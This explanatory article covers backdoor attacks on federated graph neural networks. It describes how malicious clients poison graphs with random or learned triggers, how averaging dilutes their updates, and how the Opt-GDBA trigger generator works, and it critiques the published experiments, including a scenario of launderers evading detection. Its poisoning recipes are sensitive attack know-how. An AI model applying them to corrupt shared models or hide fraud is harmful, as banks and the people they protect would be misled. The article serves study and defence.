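# Backdoor attacks in federated graph learning

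## What is federated graph learning, and how can a participant plant a backdoor in it?

In federated graph learning, several organisations train one graph neural network, a model that works on networks of connected things, without sharing their data. Each organisation, or client, trains on its own graphs and sends model parameters to a central server, which combines them into a global model. To plant a backdoor, an attacker who controls one or more clients trains on tampered graphs, so that the global model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker has chosen whenever a hidden pattern is present.

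A common example of federated graph learning is money laundering detection by banks. A single transfer rarely looks suspicious, but a pattern of transfers reveals more, such as money that circles back to its source or fans out into many accounts and comes together again. These patterns often cross several banks, but legal, privacy and confidentiality constraints often stop banks from pooling their records (*Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection*, 2026). In *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) instead trained detectors jointly on synthetic transactions. They divided the banks among 4, 8, 16 or 32 clients and ran 100 rounds of training, with each client making one pass over its own data per round. As the number of clients grew, detectors that each client trained alone became nearly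 useless, and so did joint detectors that discarded payments between clients. Both banks involved in such a payment record it. When clients kept these records, two of the architectures tested lost only 0.008 and 0.028 of their F1 score between 4 clients and 32 (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms).

Trials closer to the industry have also used artificial data. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, simulated payments across institutions and borders in *Project Aurora* (2023). Its fully federated arrangement detected about twice as many launderers as fixed rules that each bank applied alone, with 40% fewer false alarms. Swift (2025), the bank messaging cooperative, reported a similar doubling in the detection of known frauds in a trial with 13 institutions and ten million artificial transactions, though its announcement does not mention graph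 models. Swift plans a second phase on real transactions, and the next phase of *Project Aurora* aims at real-world proofs of concept. The 2023 Aurora report lists attempts by insiders and organised crime to corrupt the data as a risk of any such scheme.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. For example, the nodes can be accounts and the edges payments between them, or the nodes can be the atoms of a molecule and the edges its bonds. Each node $v$ usually has features $x_v$, a list of numbers that represent properties such as the type of atom or the age of an account. The edge between $u$ and $v$ can also have features $e_{uv}$, such as the amount, date and currency of a payment.

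Most graph neural networks compute by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were instances of one scheme. Every node starts with a state $h_v^0$ that comes from its features. In each layer the node then gathers a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and uses the total to revise its state:

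$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t,\; \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t(h_u^t, h_v^t, e_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and training determines the parameters of the message function $M_t$ and the update function $U_t$. After one layer, an account's state reflects the accounts it has dealt with directly, and after two it also reflects the accounts those have dealt with. After $T$ layers, a node's state depends only on nodes within $T$ steps of it.

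To classify a whole graph, the model needs one more operation, the readout, which turns all the final node states into a single prediction:

$$\hat{y} = R(\{h_v^T \mid v \in G\})$$

$R$ can be as simple as a sum. It must give the same result regardless of the order in which the nodes are listed, because that order is arbitrary.

Node classification skips the readout and applies a classifier to each node's final state separately. Predicting whether an account belongs to a money mule is node classification, while predicting whether a molecule is toxic is graph classification. Losavio and colleagues instead classify edges, which represent single payments. A pattern that an attacker places anywhere in a molecule feeds into the readout and can change the prediction for the whole molecule, but a pattern in a payment network can affect predictions only for accounts within $T$ steps of it.

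### One round of federated averaging

The usual way to combine the clients' work is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for mobile phones. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some of the $K$ clients at random and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains from that point on its own data, by ordinary gradient descent, and returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server takes a weighted average,

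$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the clients taking part. Then the next round begins from $w_{t+1}$. Many studies of graph backdoors simplify the weights and count every client equally, among them Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *More is Better (Mostly)*, the first work on backdoors in this setting.

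McMahan and colleagues trained two neural networks to recognise digits and then averaged their parameters. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random points, but when they had started from the same point, it did better on the full training set than either network. In each round, federated averaging starts all clients from the same parameters, so the average can keep some of what each client learnt. Presumably this helps a malicious client as much as an honest one.

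### How the graphs lie across clients

What a client is able to tamper with depends on what it holds. There are three main arrangements.

In the first, every client has its own complete graphs. *FedGraphNN* (2021), a software system and benchmark, gives the example of research institutes that each hold a limited set of molecules or proteins with labels from expensive experiments. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, point out that this case resembles federated learning on images, since each graph can serve as one training example. Banks also fit if each customer is a separate small graph of transactions, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*. Both Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues attack models of this kind.

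Alternatively, each client may hold one part of a single large network. In this division, which the literature calls horizontal, the clients have different nodes but record the same kinds of features and labels. According to the position paper *Federated Graph Learning* (2021), the main drawback is that edges between two clients' parts are lost. For example, an account's neighbour two payments away may be at another bank, where message passing can't reach it. Clients can compute on their own part alone, or they can exchange intermediate node states through the server at every layer, as Bourgerie and colleagues describe. The second option gives a malicious client another way to influence the others' computations, besides the parameters it submits.

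In the third arrangement, called vertical, all clients have the same nodes but record different features for them. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) gives the example of a bank and an online shop that share customers and want to build a credit model together. Each computes node states from its own data, the states are combined into a joint representation, and the party that holds the labels makes the prediction. The clients' edges may differ too, according to *A Comprehensive Data-centric Overview of Federated Graph Learning* (2025). For example, the shop records who bought from whom, while the bank records who paid whom. Each client contributes node states rather than a complete model for the server to average, and a client without labels cannot falsify any.

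### Planting the backdoor

A backdoor makes a model assign the attacker's target label to any input that contains a trigger, which is a pattern of nodes, edges or features. Let $f$ be the backdoored model, $G$ a clean graph with true label $y$, and $G_g$ the same graph with trigger $g$ inserted. The attacker wants $f(G_g) = y_t$, where $y_t$ is the target label. The attacker also wants $f(G) = y$, because a model that failed on clean inputs would not stay in use for long.

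The recipe of Xu and colleagues shows how little the attacker has to do. A malicious client first generates a small random graph to serve as the trigger. In their main experiments it has a fifth as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset, and each pair of its nodes is joined with probability 0.8. For graphs of 30 nodes that means a trigger of 6 nodes, which form 15 pairs and so have about 12 edges. The client then takes 20% of its training graphs, all with labels other than the target (this fraction is the poisoning rate). In each it picks six nodes at random, replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger, and changes the graph's label to the target. The rest of its data stays as it was. Then it trains in the normal way on both parts:

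$$\min_{w} \sum_{G \in D_{\text{trigger}}} \ell(f_w(G), y_t) \;+ \sum_{(G,y) \in D_{\text{clean}}} \ell(f_w(G), y)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. The first sum teaches the model the trigger and the second keeps it accurate on everything else.

After the tampering, the client follows the protocol exactly. The server never sees the graphs, and Xu and colleagues observe that existing federated frameworks have no way to check whether a client trained correctly. A more aggressive attacker could also multiply its parameters by a large factor before sending them. Xu and colleagues chose not to do this because robust aggregation, a family of server rules that give outlying updates less weight, can detect it.

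Relabelling is the standard method, and *Hide and Find* (2026) still describes backdoor attacks on federated graph learning as combining relabelling with triggers that are either fixed or customized for each graph.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in these studies controls a fraction of the clients, called the malicious share. Yang and colleagues assume that the malicious clients know their own training graphs and the global model they receive each round. Xu and colleagues assume that they also know the number of participants and the server's aggregation rule, arguing that a federated system reveals these to every participant. The attacker cannot alter the server's computation or the training of honest clients, and in both studies it poisons in every round. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) classes this as a "gray-box" attack, in which the attacker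 has partial access to the model. *FedLSG* (2026), which concerns clients that hold parts of one network, assumes a somewhat stronger attacker, who may compromise different clients in different rounds.

After training, someone must also insert the trigger into the graph to be classified. In Yang and colleagues' account, the malicious clients receive the final global model, as every client does, and insert the trigger into their own test graphs. But a bank that wanted to overlook its own launderers could simply ignore the model's alarm. The attack makes more sense if someone else relies on the model's output, such as a supervisor, or if the triggered graph reaches an honest client, which runs the same global model and so has the same backdoor. For example, a launderer with accounts at an honest bank might make a series of payments that trace out the trigger. However, payments can only add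 edges to a graph, and the recipe above also requires deleting existing ones. Yang and colleagues skip this step in their experiments and write the trigger directly into the test data.

### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe the result. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(G_{i,g}) = y_t\right]$$

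where $G_{i,g}$ is the $i$-th test graph with the trigger inserted and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues insert triggers only into graphs whose true label differs from the target, since the others would count as successes for free. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. Yang and colleagues call the two "backdoor accuracy" and "main task accuracy".

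An attack success rate needs a baseline. If a two-class model that nobody has attacked wrongly puts a quarter of the non-target graphs in the target class, its attack success rate is already about 25%, even if the trigger has no effect. With ten classes, random guessing gives a rate of 10%.

A backdoor usually reduces the global model's accuracy on clean graphs only slightly. With one or two malicious clients among five, Xu and colleagues measured drops of between 0.01 and 4.45 percentage points across three datasets and three architectures. A client testing the model on its own clean graphs would have trouble distinguishing such a drop from ordinary variation between training runs.

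### Dilution

Averaging weakens a malicious client's update, an effect called dilution. With equal weights, one malicious client among five supplies 20% of the new global model, and one among 100 supplies 1%. If the server uses the original weights $n_k/n$, the client's weight is its share of the data, so a large bank's update is diluted less than a small one's. A malicious client can also exaggerate $n_k$ if the server can't verify it. Selecting clients at random doesn't change a client's average weight. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, the malicious client takes part in one round in ten and has a weight of 10% when it does, which averages to 1%.

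These percentages are weights on parameters, and they do not translate directly into success rates because the attacker gets another chance in every round. As a simplified example, suppose that the malicious client always returns a model with the complete backdoor, that the honest clients leave the model's response to the trigger unchanged, and that this response averages in proportion to the weights. With $K$ equally weighted clients, the part of the backdoor still missing then shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/K$ per round. Reaching 90% of the full backdoor takes 11 rounds with five clients and 230 rounds with a hundred.

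In practice, honest clients change the model as they train, which may weaken or remove the backdoor, so a lone attacker in a large federation could fall well short of its goal. On TRIANGLES, a synthetic dataset with ten classes, Xu and colleagues found that a single attacker's success rate dropped sharply as the number of clients rose from 5 to 10 and 20. With 100 clients, it was between 1.1% and 7.6% in every configuration, which is below random guessing. An attacker can regain weight by controlling more clients. For example, 20 malicious clients among 100 have a combined weight of 20%, the same as one among five. They may all train on the same trigger (a centralised attack) or each on a different piece of it (a distributed attack).

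### Why image triggers do not carry over

Researchers developed backdoors for federated image models first, using simple triggers such as a small square in the top left corner of a picture. Every picture in the dataset has the same dimensions, so the corner always corresponds to the same inputs, and the model can learn to react to their values.

Unlike the pixels of an image, the nodes of a graph have no fixed positions, and message passing and the readout ignore the order in which the file lists them. The model can therefore recognise a trigger only by its shape, its features and its surroundings. The attacker doesn't need to put the trigger in one exact position, but still has to choose where to put it in each graph, and methods for images don't help with that choice. Yang and colleagues point out that the important pixels tend to lie close together in images with the same label, while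 the crucial nodes of two graphs with the same label can be in quite different places. Trigger nodes also receive messages from their neighbours, so the same six nodes end up with different states in different graphs.

Graph size is a further complication. Six nodes make up 20% of a 30-node graph but 2% of a 300-node one, so if the readout is an average, the trigger nodes' direct contribution is ten times weaker in the larger graph. A sticker on a photograph changes only pixel values, but according to Yang and colleagues, the equivalent change in a graph, to node features alone, is not effective enough, and the trigger has to involve edges as well. Rewiring edges is a more drastic change. Any organic chemist who looked at the molecule would notice six atoms with twelve bonds among them.

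The lack of fixed positions also matters when several clients split a trigger among themselves. Xu and colleagues describe an attack on images in which four malicious clients each train on a quarter of the corner square, and at test time the quarters fit back together in the same corner. In a graph, each piece goes on randomly chosen nodes, so the pieces may be close together or far apart.

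## Does splitting a trigger across several clients make the attack stronger?

In most published comparisons, malicious clients that each train on a different piece of a trigger succeed more often than a single client that trains on the whole trigger. But these distributed attacks usually also have more malicious clients and more poisoned data, which alone could explain much of the difference. When Yang and colleagues let several clients use the whole trigger, the distributed attack's success rate was still 4 to 18 percentage points higher, though splitting was probably not the cause.

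### The original attack on images

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that one or more participants can plant a backdoor through model replacement, in which a malicious client scales up its update until it outweighs the honest clients' updates. All malicious clients in that attack used the same trigger, whereas Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, gave each one a different piece of the trigger. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the full trigger was four short lines of white pixels in the top left corner, and each of four malicious clients trained on one line. They also attacked two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and a set of 1.8 million loan records, in which three clients each altered two of the trigger's six features.

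When the malicious clients sent poisoned updates in every round, the distributed attack succeeded more often than the centralised attack on all four datasets. In another test, each malicious client sent only one poisoned update, multiplied by 100. Fifty rounds later, the distributed attack still worked on 89% of triggered MNIST digits, while the centralised attack worked on 21%.

Xie and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving both attacks almost the same total number of altered pixels. But each image in the distributed attack carries only a quarter of the trigger, so matching the pixel totals gives that attack about four times as many relabelled images. In the image tests with continuous poisoning, four of the ten clients in each round were also malicious under the distributed attack, compared with one under the centralised attack.

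In an appendix, Xie and colleagues let the lone attacker submit as many scaled updates as the distributed attackers, with proportionally fewer poisoned examples in each. The distributed attack did better on MNIST and the loan records, but the centralised attack did better on both sets of photographs. The test gives both attacks the same number of poisoned updates, but Xie and colleagues consider it not entirely fair because one client attacks several times. When the lone attacker instead used a fraction of its data for each update and kept its poisoning rate the same, the distributed backdoor lasted longer on all three image datasets.

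The pieces of an image trigger work best together. In one example, the backdoored model still classified a handwritten 4 correctly when the image contained any one of the trigger's four lines, but classified it as a 2, the target label, when the image contained all four. The distance between the pieces also mattered. When Xie and colleagues moved them to the four corners of the image, the attack mostly failed, possibly because image models process small regions at a time. This suggests that splitting a trigger may work poorly on graphs, where the pieces land on random nodes.

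### Random triggers on graphs

Xu and colleagues applied the idea to graphs. Each malicious client follows the procedure described above but uses its own local trigger, a type of random graph called an Erdős–Rényi graph. Earlier work on backdoors in ordinary graph models had found that these graphs made more effective triggers than two other kinds.

For images, the attacker can create local triggers by cutting up a global trigger. Dividing a graph into prescribed subgraphs is computationally hard, so Xu and colleagues generate the local triggers first and take their union as the global trigger. In the centralised attack, one malicious client trains on this union. At test time, they insert the union into the test graphs for both attacks.

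The global trigger therefore grows with the number of malicious clients. NCI1, a set of 4,110 molecules, has about 30 nodes per graph, so a local trigger has six nodes. Two local triggers make a global trigger of 12 nodes, and three make one of 18, or 60% of an average molecule.

The other two datasets are PROTEINS_full, with 1,113 protein graphs, and TRIANGLES, with 45,000 synthetic graphs. Xu and colleagues trained three architectures that differ in how a node combines its neighbours' states. GCN takes an average that depends on how many neighbours each node has, GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE can use any of several combining functions. In the main experiments, two or three of five clients were malicious (40% or 60%). On TRIANGLES, which is large enough to divide further, the researchers also tried 10 and 20 clients with the same malicious shares, and 100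 clients with shares of 5% to 20%. They averaged the results of each experiment over ten runs. They also tested a defence, but the results below are all for plain averaging.

With two malicious clients among five, the distributed attack did at least about as well as the centralised one in every combination of model and dataset except GCN on TRIANGLES. The clearest example is GAT on NCI1, where the distributed attack's success rate was 17.5 points higher with two malicious clients and 20.7 points higher with three. On TRIANGLES, the distributed attack kept its success rate as the number of clients rose from 5 to 20, because the share of malicious clients stayed the same. The centralised attack became less effective because its single attacker made up a smaller share of the clients.

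The experiment with 100 clients is less favourable to the distributed attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the distributed attack first and the centralised attack second.

| Architecture | 5 local triggers | 10 local triggers | 15 local triggers | 20 local triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.0 / 6.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 1.3 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| GAT | 3.9 / 1.5 | 3.7 / 1.1 | 7.0 / 1.2 | 8.0 / 1.5 |
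| GraphSAGE | 6.9 / 7.6 | 8.8 / 2.9 | 10.9 / 2.9 | 20.5 / 5.5 |

Only GraphSAGE with 15 or 20 malicious clients exceeds the 10% expected from random guessing. The centralised attack does better in three of the twelve cells, although it always uses only one malicious client. With GCN, twenty malicious clients gain less than half a point over one.

The global trigger in the last column is also larger than the average TRIANGLES graph. It combines twenty local triggers of about four nodes each, or about 80 nodes in total, while the average graph has 21. In a typical test graph, the local triggers must overlap and overwrite one another's edges.

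*Unveiling the Threat* (Xu, Koffas and Picek, 2024) extended the comparison to two social network datasets. COLLAB contains the collaboration networks of 5,000 physicists, and IMDB-BINARY contains those of 1,000 film actors. When two of the five clients were malicious, the distributed attack was stronger against GCN and GAT, with a lead of about 10 points for GAT on IMDB-BINARY. The two attacks were about equally strong against GraphSAGE.

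With three malicious clients, the centralised attack became notably weaker on these social networks, especially for GCN and GraphSAGE. Xu, Koffas and Picek suggest that the larger global trigger was too much for a single malicious model to learn. In the earlier experiments on molecules and TRIANGLES, however, the centralised attack had generally become more successful with the larger global trigger. There, they used limited model capacity to explain why individual local triggers did no better or even became weaker. Because limited capacity can explain either result, it is hard to test with these experiments.

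### Trigger size and density

On TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE and two malicious clients, the success rate of the distributed attack rose from 9% to 80% when Xu and colleagues increased each local trigger from 15% to 30% of the average graph's nodes, or from about three nodes to six. Accuracy on clean graphs barely changed. Three nodes can have at most three edges and six can have up to 15, so at the density of 0.8 used here, the expected number of edges in each local trigger rose from 2.4 to 12. The global trigger grew from about six nodes to 12, which is more than half of an average graph. An attacker who can make only small changes to a graph could not use a trigger this large.

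A higher poisoning rate also helped, but less than a larger trigger did. With three malicious clients, raising the probability of an edge in the trigger from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the distributed attack's success rate from 30% to 48%. Only about 16% of node pairs share an edge in an average TRIANGLES graph, so a denser trigger stands out more. The centralised attack showed no clear trend with density. Xu and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which hides any small effect when only one client is malicious.

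### Why one local trigger often works as well as all of them

In the image attack, the global trigger activated the distributed backdoor much more often than a single piece of it (a local trigger) did, and local triggers worked poorly on a centralised backdoor. In graphs the difference mostly disappears. On NCI1 and TRIANGLES, a single local trigger activated the distributed backdoor about as often as the global trigger did, except with GraphSAGE on TRIANGLES. On PROTEINS_full, the global trigger did as well as the local triggers or better. A single local trigger also often worked as well as the global trigger on the centralised backdoor, which is more surprising because the malicious client had trained only on the global trigger. Both patterns appeared again on COLLAB and IMDB-BINARY.

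To find the source of this effect, Xu and colleagues tested the malicious client's model in the centralised attack on NCI1 with GraphSAGE, before the server averaged it with the others. It already responded to each local trigger almost as strongly as to the global one, so the effect arises during the client's training and carries over to the global model.

They attribute this to the random placement of the trigger pieces. The pieces of the image trigger were less than three pixels apart, and the model learnt them as one pattern. In a graph, the pieces land on random nodes, often far apart, and their relative position changes from one training graph to the next. The model therefore has no consistent overall pattern to learn and learns the pieces separately. This fits with how message passing works. If two pieces are far enough apart, no node's state reflects both, and the model can combine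 them only in the readout.

The local triggers may also be too similar to count as different. Nodes have no fixed order and the placement is random, so triggers can differ only in shape. Xu, Koffas and Picek set the features of trigger nodes according to their number of neighbours, so features add no variety. On NCI1, a local trigger has six nodes and on average 12 of the 15 possible edges, and six nodes with 12 edges can form only five shapes. On TRIANGLES, if the triggers have four nodes, only 11 shapes are possible, so 20 malicious clients cannot each have their own. At a density of 0.8, about two thirds of these four-node triggers will have at least five of the six possible edges.

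A model that had learnt to react to any small, dense cluster would respond to both the local triggers and the global trigger. This would also explain why denser triggers worked better on TRIANGLES. But density can't be the full explanation, because local triggers also matched the global one on IMDB-BINARY, where about half of all node pairs in an average graph already share an edge. The backdoored model could be tested with a new random trigger that no client had trained on. If that trigger worked as well as the others, the model must have learnt something more general than the attackers' particular shapes.

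For triggers with a learned shape, Yang and colleagues found that the global trigger did succeed more often than any client's own.

### More malicious clients, or a better trigger?

In the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, the distributed attack had two or three malicious clients and the centralised attack had one. Every malicious client poisoned the same fraction of its graphs. If the NCI1 training graphs were spread evenly over the five clients, each client would hold about 660, and each malicious client would poison about 130 of them. The distributed attack would then have about 260 or 390 poisoned graphs, compared with 130 for the centralised attack. The distributed attack also had 40% or 60% of the weight in the average, compared with 20% for the centralised attack.

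Extra weight can produce a large lead without any splitting. As a simplified example, suppose that malicious clients with a combined weight $s$ always return a model with the complete backdoor, and that honest training removes half of the backdoor every round. If $b_t$ is the strength of the backdoor after round $t$, from 0 to 1, then

$$b_{t+1} = s + (1-s)\,\frac{b_t}{2}$$

and the backdoor settles at a strength of $2s/(1+s)$. With one malicious client among five this is 0.33, and with two it is 0.57, even if both use the same trigger. Success rates don't follow directly from such a strength, but a lead of 17.5 points is well within what two attackers might gain over one.

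Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the distributed attack had more poisoned data, and they use this to explain why it sometimes reduced clean accuracy more. For example, with three malicious clients, it reduced GraphSAGE's clean accuracy on TRIANGLES by 5.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the centralized attack.

Splitting itself may help because each client has a smaller pattern to learn. If any one of several patterns is enough to activate the backdoor, a test graph that contains all of them also gives it several chances to activate. But when clients share a trigger, the global model sees more examples of that trigger. Xu and colleagues ran a side test in which all malicious clients used the same local trigger. This test is a better measure of splitting than their main comparison because it holds the number of attackers and the amount of poisoned data constant. They report only that the attack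 was "not stronger" than with different triggers, without giving figures. This is consistent with either a benefit from splitting or no difference.

### Several clients with one shared trigger

Yang and colleagues reran the comparison with several malicious clients in both attacks. They used 40 clients (20 for MUTAG, the smallest dataset), and the server picked half of them in each round. By default, a fifth of the clients were malicious and inserted four-node triggers into half of their training graphs. In the centralised attack, all malicious clients used the same trigger, a complete graph, in which every pair of nodes shares an edge. In the distributed attack, each malicious client used a sparser random trigger. The datasets include Bitcoin transactions, molecules, proteins, scientific collaborations and online discussions.

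The table below gives the attack success rates in percent. The last column uses a larger test-time trigger, discussed below.

| Dataset | Centralised | Distributed | Distributed, with all local triggers added together at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 57 | 63 | 85 |
| MUTAG | 48 | 52 | 61 |
| PROTEINS | 33 | 51 | 69 |
| DD | 33 | 40 | 58 |
| COLLAB | 37 | 54 | 68 |
| RDT-M5K | 40 | 57 | 69 |

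The distributed attack has a higher success rate on every dataset, by between 4 points (MUTAG) and 18 points (PROTEINS). With other shares of malicious clients and other trigger sizes, Yang and colleagues report leads of 2 to 29 points. Some of the absolute rates overstate the attack's effect, because the researchers put triggers into all test graphs, apparently including those that already had the target label. Half of the BITCOIN test graphs already had that label, so a model without any backdoor would score around 50%.

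The two attacks were also not matched as the paper describes. Yang and colleagues state that they equalised the total number of trigger edges by keeping the share of malicious clients multiplied by the edges per trigger the same for both attacks. But their results list both attacks at the same malicious share, with six edges in the centralised trigger and four in each local trigger. Eight clients with four edges each have 32 edges in total, and the centralised attack would need about 5.3 clients to match that. The same mismatch occurs with three-node triggers (three edges against two) and five-node triggers (ten against six).

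How to read this comparison depends on which statement is wrong. If the malicious shares were equal, the centralised attack had more edges per trigger and still did worse, which suggests that splitting helps. If Yang and colleagues instead used fewer centralised clients to equalise the edges, the distributed attack again had more attackers, so its lead is weak evidence about splitting. Equal shares seem more likely, since equalising the edges would require 5.3 centralised clients, which is impossible, and the results give no separate share for the centralised attack.

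Even with equal shares, it is hard to credit the distributed attack's lead to variety among its local triggers. Yang and colleagues were largely comparing sparse triggers with dense ones. Three nodes with two edges can form only a path, so every malicious client in the distributed attack must have trained on the same three-node trigger, unless the triggers also differed in their node features. The distributed attack still had a success rate of 47% on PROTEINS, against 32% for the centralised attack. Four nodes with four edges can form only two shapes, a ring or a triangle with a tail, and eight malicious clients had to share them.

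It is unclear why sparser triggers should work better, and Xu and colleagues found the opposite for the distributed attack on TRIANGLES. Yang and colleagues also inserted a complete graph at test time for both attacks, which should have favoured the centralised attack because only its clients had trained on a complete graph. A cleaner experiment would give both attacks the same number of malicious clients, poisoned graphs and edges per trigger, and use triggers large enough to have many distinct shapes.

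### The size of the test-time trigger

Yang and colleagues used a small trigger at test time, whereas Xu and colleagues had combined all the local triggers. With eight malicious clients and four nodes per local trigger, the combined trigger would have 32 nodes, more than twice the size of an average BITCOIN graph. When Yang and colleagues also tested their distributed attack with the combined trigger (last column of the table above), the success rate rose by between 9 and 22 points. This increase is larger than the distributed attack's lead over the centralised one on three of the six datasets, and equal to it on PROTEINS.

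The larger trigger also changed the test graphs more. On NetSim, a measure of how similar two graphs are in structure, the triggered MUTAG graphs scored 0.88 with the small trigger and 0.41 with the large one. On DD, whose graphs are larger, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.95.

Xu and colleagues used the same test-time trigger for both attacks, so the trigger's size does not by itself explain why the distributed attack did better in their experiments. But its large size probably raised the success rates they report. An attacker who has to create the trigger with real payments, or who wants it to go unnoticed, would have to use a smaller one and should expect to succeed less often.

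## How much does learning the trigger's position and shape add?

On a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, learning both the trigger's position and its shape raised the attack success rate from 63% to 99%. Learning only one of them also helped, shape somewhat more than position, but learning both helped far more. However, a learned trigger is tailored to both the graph and the trained model, so some of its success may come from weaknesses the model would have had without poisoning.

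The result comes from Opt-GDBA, the main attack that Yang and colleagues propose, with their random-trigger distributed attack as the baseline. Opt-GDBA replaces the random position and shape with a trainable trigger generator that takes a graph as input and outputs the nodes to alter, the edges among them and their features. Two graphs can therefore receive quite different triggers.

### Choosing the nodes

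The generator gives every node $v$ one score based on the graph's edges and another based on node features. The node's importance is the product of the two:

$$s_v = s_v^{\text{edge}} \times s_v^{\text{feature}}$$

An invented example has seven accounts, A to G, with payments between the pairs A–B, A–D, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and F–G. Suppose the generator scores them as follows.

| Account | Edge score | Feature score | Importance |
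|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Multiplying the two scores favours nodes that do reasonably well on both. D has the most payment partners, but its feature score is so low that it ranks behind E. Averaging the scores would have put D ahead (0.55 against 0.50).

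The attacker can fix the trigger size in advance and take the nodes with the highest importance scores. With a size of four, the trigger goes on A, B, C and E, although E's importance is only about a third of C's. Alternatively, the attacker can have Opt-GDBA set the size by grouping nodes with similar scores and using the top group, which here is A, B and C.

This second option needs a rule for the number of groups, and Opt-GDBA uses the gap statistic, a standard method in cluster analysis. Let $W_k$ be the sum of squared distances between the scores and the mean of their own group when there are $k$ groups. More groups always fit more tightly, so the method compares $W_k$ with its value for scores scattered at random over the same range:

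$$\text{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log W_k^{\text{random}}\big] - \log W_k$$

A large gap means the groups are tighter than chance would produce. In the example, going from one group to two cuts $W_k$ from 0.66 to 0.02, about 28-fold, while the same step would cut it only fourfold for seven evenly spaced scores. Adding a third group cuts it a further 2.9-fold, not much more than the 2.3-fold for evenly spaced scores, so two groups is the natural choice.

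With this option, the trigger can be larger in some graphs than in others. This complicates comparisons with fixed triggers, since larger triggers are usually stronger.

### Learning the edges and features

Once it has the nodes, the generator designs the pattern using attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each item in a set based on the others. One attention component handles the possible edges between the chosen nodes, and another handles the nodes' features.

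Suppose the attacker in the example chose a size of four, so the trigger covers A, B, C and E. These accounts form six pairs, and the generator might give A–B a weight of 0.9, A–C 0.8, A–E 0.7, C–E 0.6, B–C 0.3 and B–E 0.2. If it keeps every edge above 0.5, the trigger is a triangle of A, C and E with B attached to A. To insert this trigger, the attacker adds three edges (A–C, A–E and C–E) and deletes the existing one between B and C. The edges to D and F don't change.

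A four-node trigger can change at most six edges, whether it is learned or random, so its size need not make a learned trigger easier to notice. The choice of nodes would be a bigger problem for a real launderer. A random trigger can use any accounts, including the launderer's own, but Opt-GDBA picks specific accounts, which the launderer may not control.

Opt-GDBA also makes the malicious clients' triggers differ from one another, which keeps the attack distributed. Triggers this small can't vary much through their edges alone. The generator can vary them far more by also learning their features and producing a new pattern for every graph.

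### Training the generator and the model in turn

In Opt-GDBA, a malicious client alternates between training its local model $f_w$ and its generator $g_\phi$. Training the generator requires a model to test its triggers on, and training the model requires graphs that contain those triggers.

In a round, the client starts from the global model it has just received. With the generator fixed, it poisons some of its graphs with generated triggers and trains the local model by the basic recipe. Then it fixes the model and adjusts the generator so that triggered graphs move closer to the target label:

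$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{G} \ell\big(f_w(G \oplus g_\phi(G)),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $G \oplus g_\phi(G)$ is the graph $G$ with its own generated trigger inserted. The client sends only the model to the server and keeps the generator.

This arrangement helps the attacker counter dilution. After each round of averaging, a client with a generator can look for triggers that still work on the diluted model, while a client with a random trigger has to teach the model the same pattern again. For example, if honest training has removed the model's response to a triangle but left some response to a particular combination of features, the generator can shift towards those features.

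A learned trigger is harder to use at test time than a fixed one, which anyone can memorise and pass on. To use Opt-GDBA, someone has to run the generator on the graph to be classified, and so must know that graph. In the banking example, the launderer would need to know the transactions that the honest bank will feed into the model, including other people's.

### Success rates against random triggers

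Yang and colleagues tested Opt-GDBA on the same six datasets and in the same setting as the random attack. Its success rate exceeded 90% on almost all the datasets. On BITCOIN, the success rate rose from 63% with the random attack to 99% with Opt-GDBA. On DD, a set of protein graphs with about 284 nodes on average, it rose from 40% to 78% or 86%, depending on how the attacker set the trigger size.

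A single malicious client among 40 still reached success rates of 67% to 78%, although its average weight in the global model is 2.5%. In the previous section's simplified model, where honest training removes half the backdoor in each round, such a client would sustain only about 5% of a complete backdoor. The generator's ability to adapt could explain part of the difference. The measure may also inflate the success rates if the triggered test graphs again include those that already had the target label.

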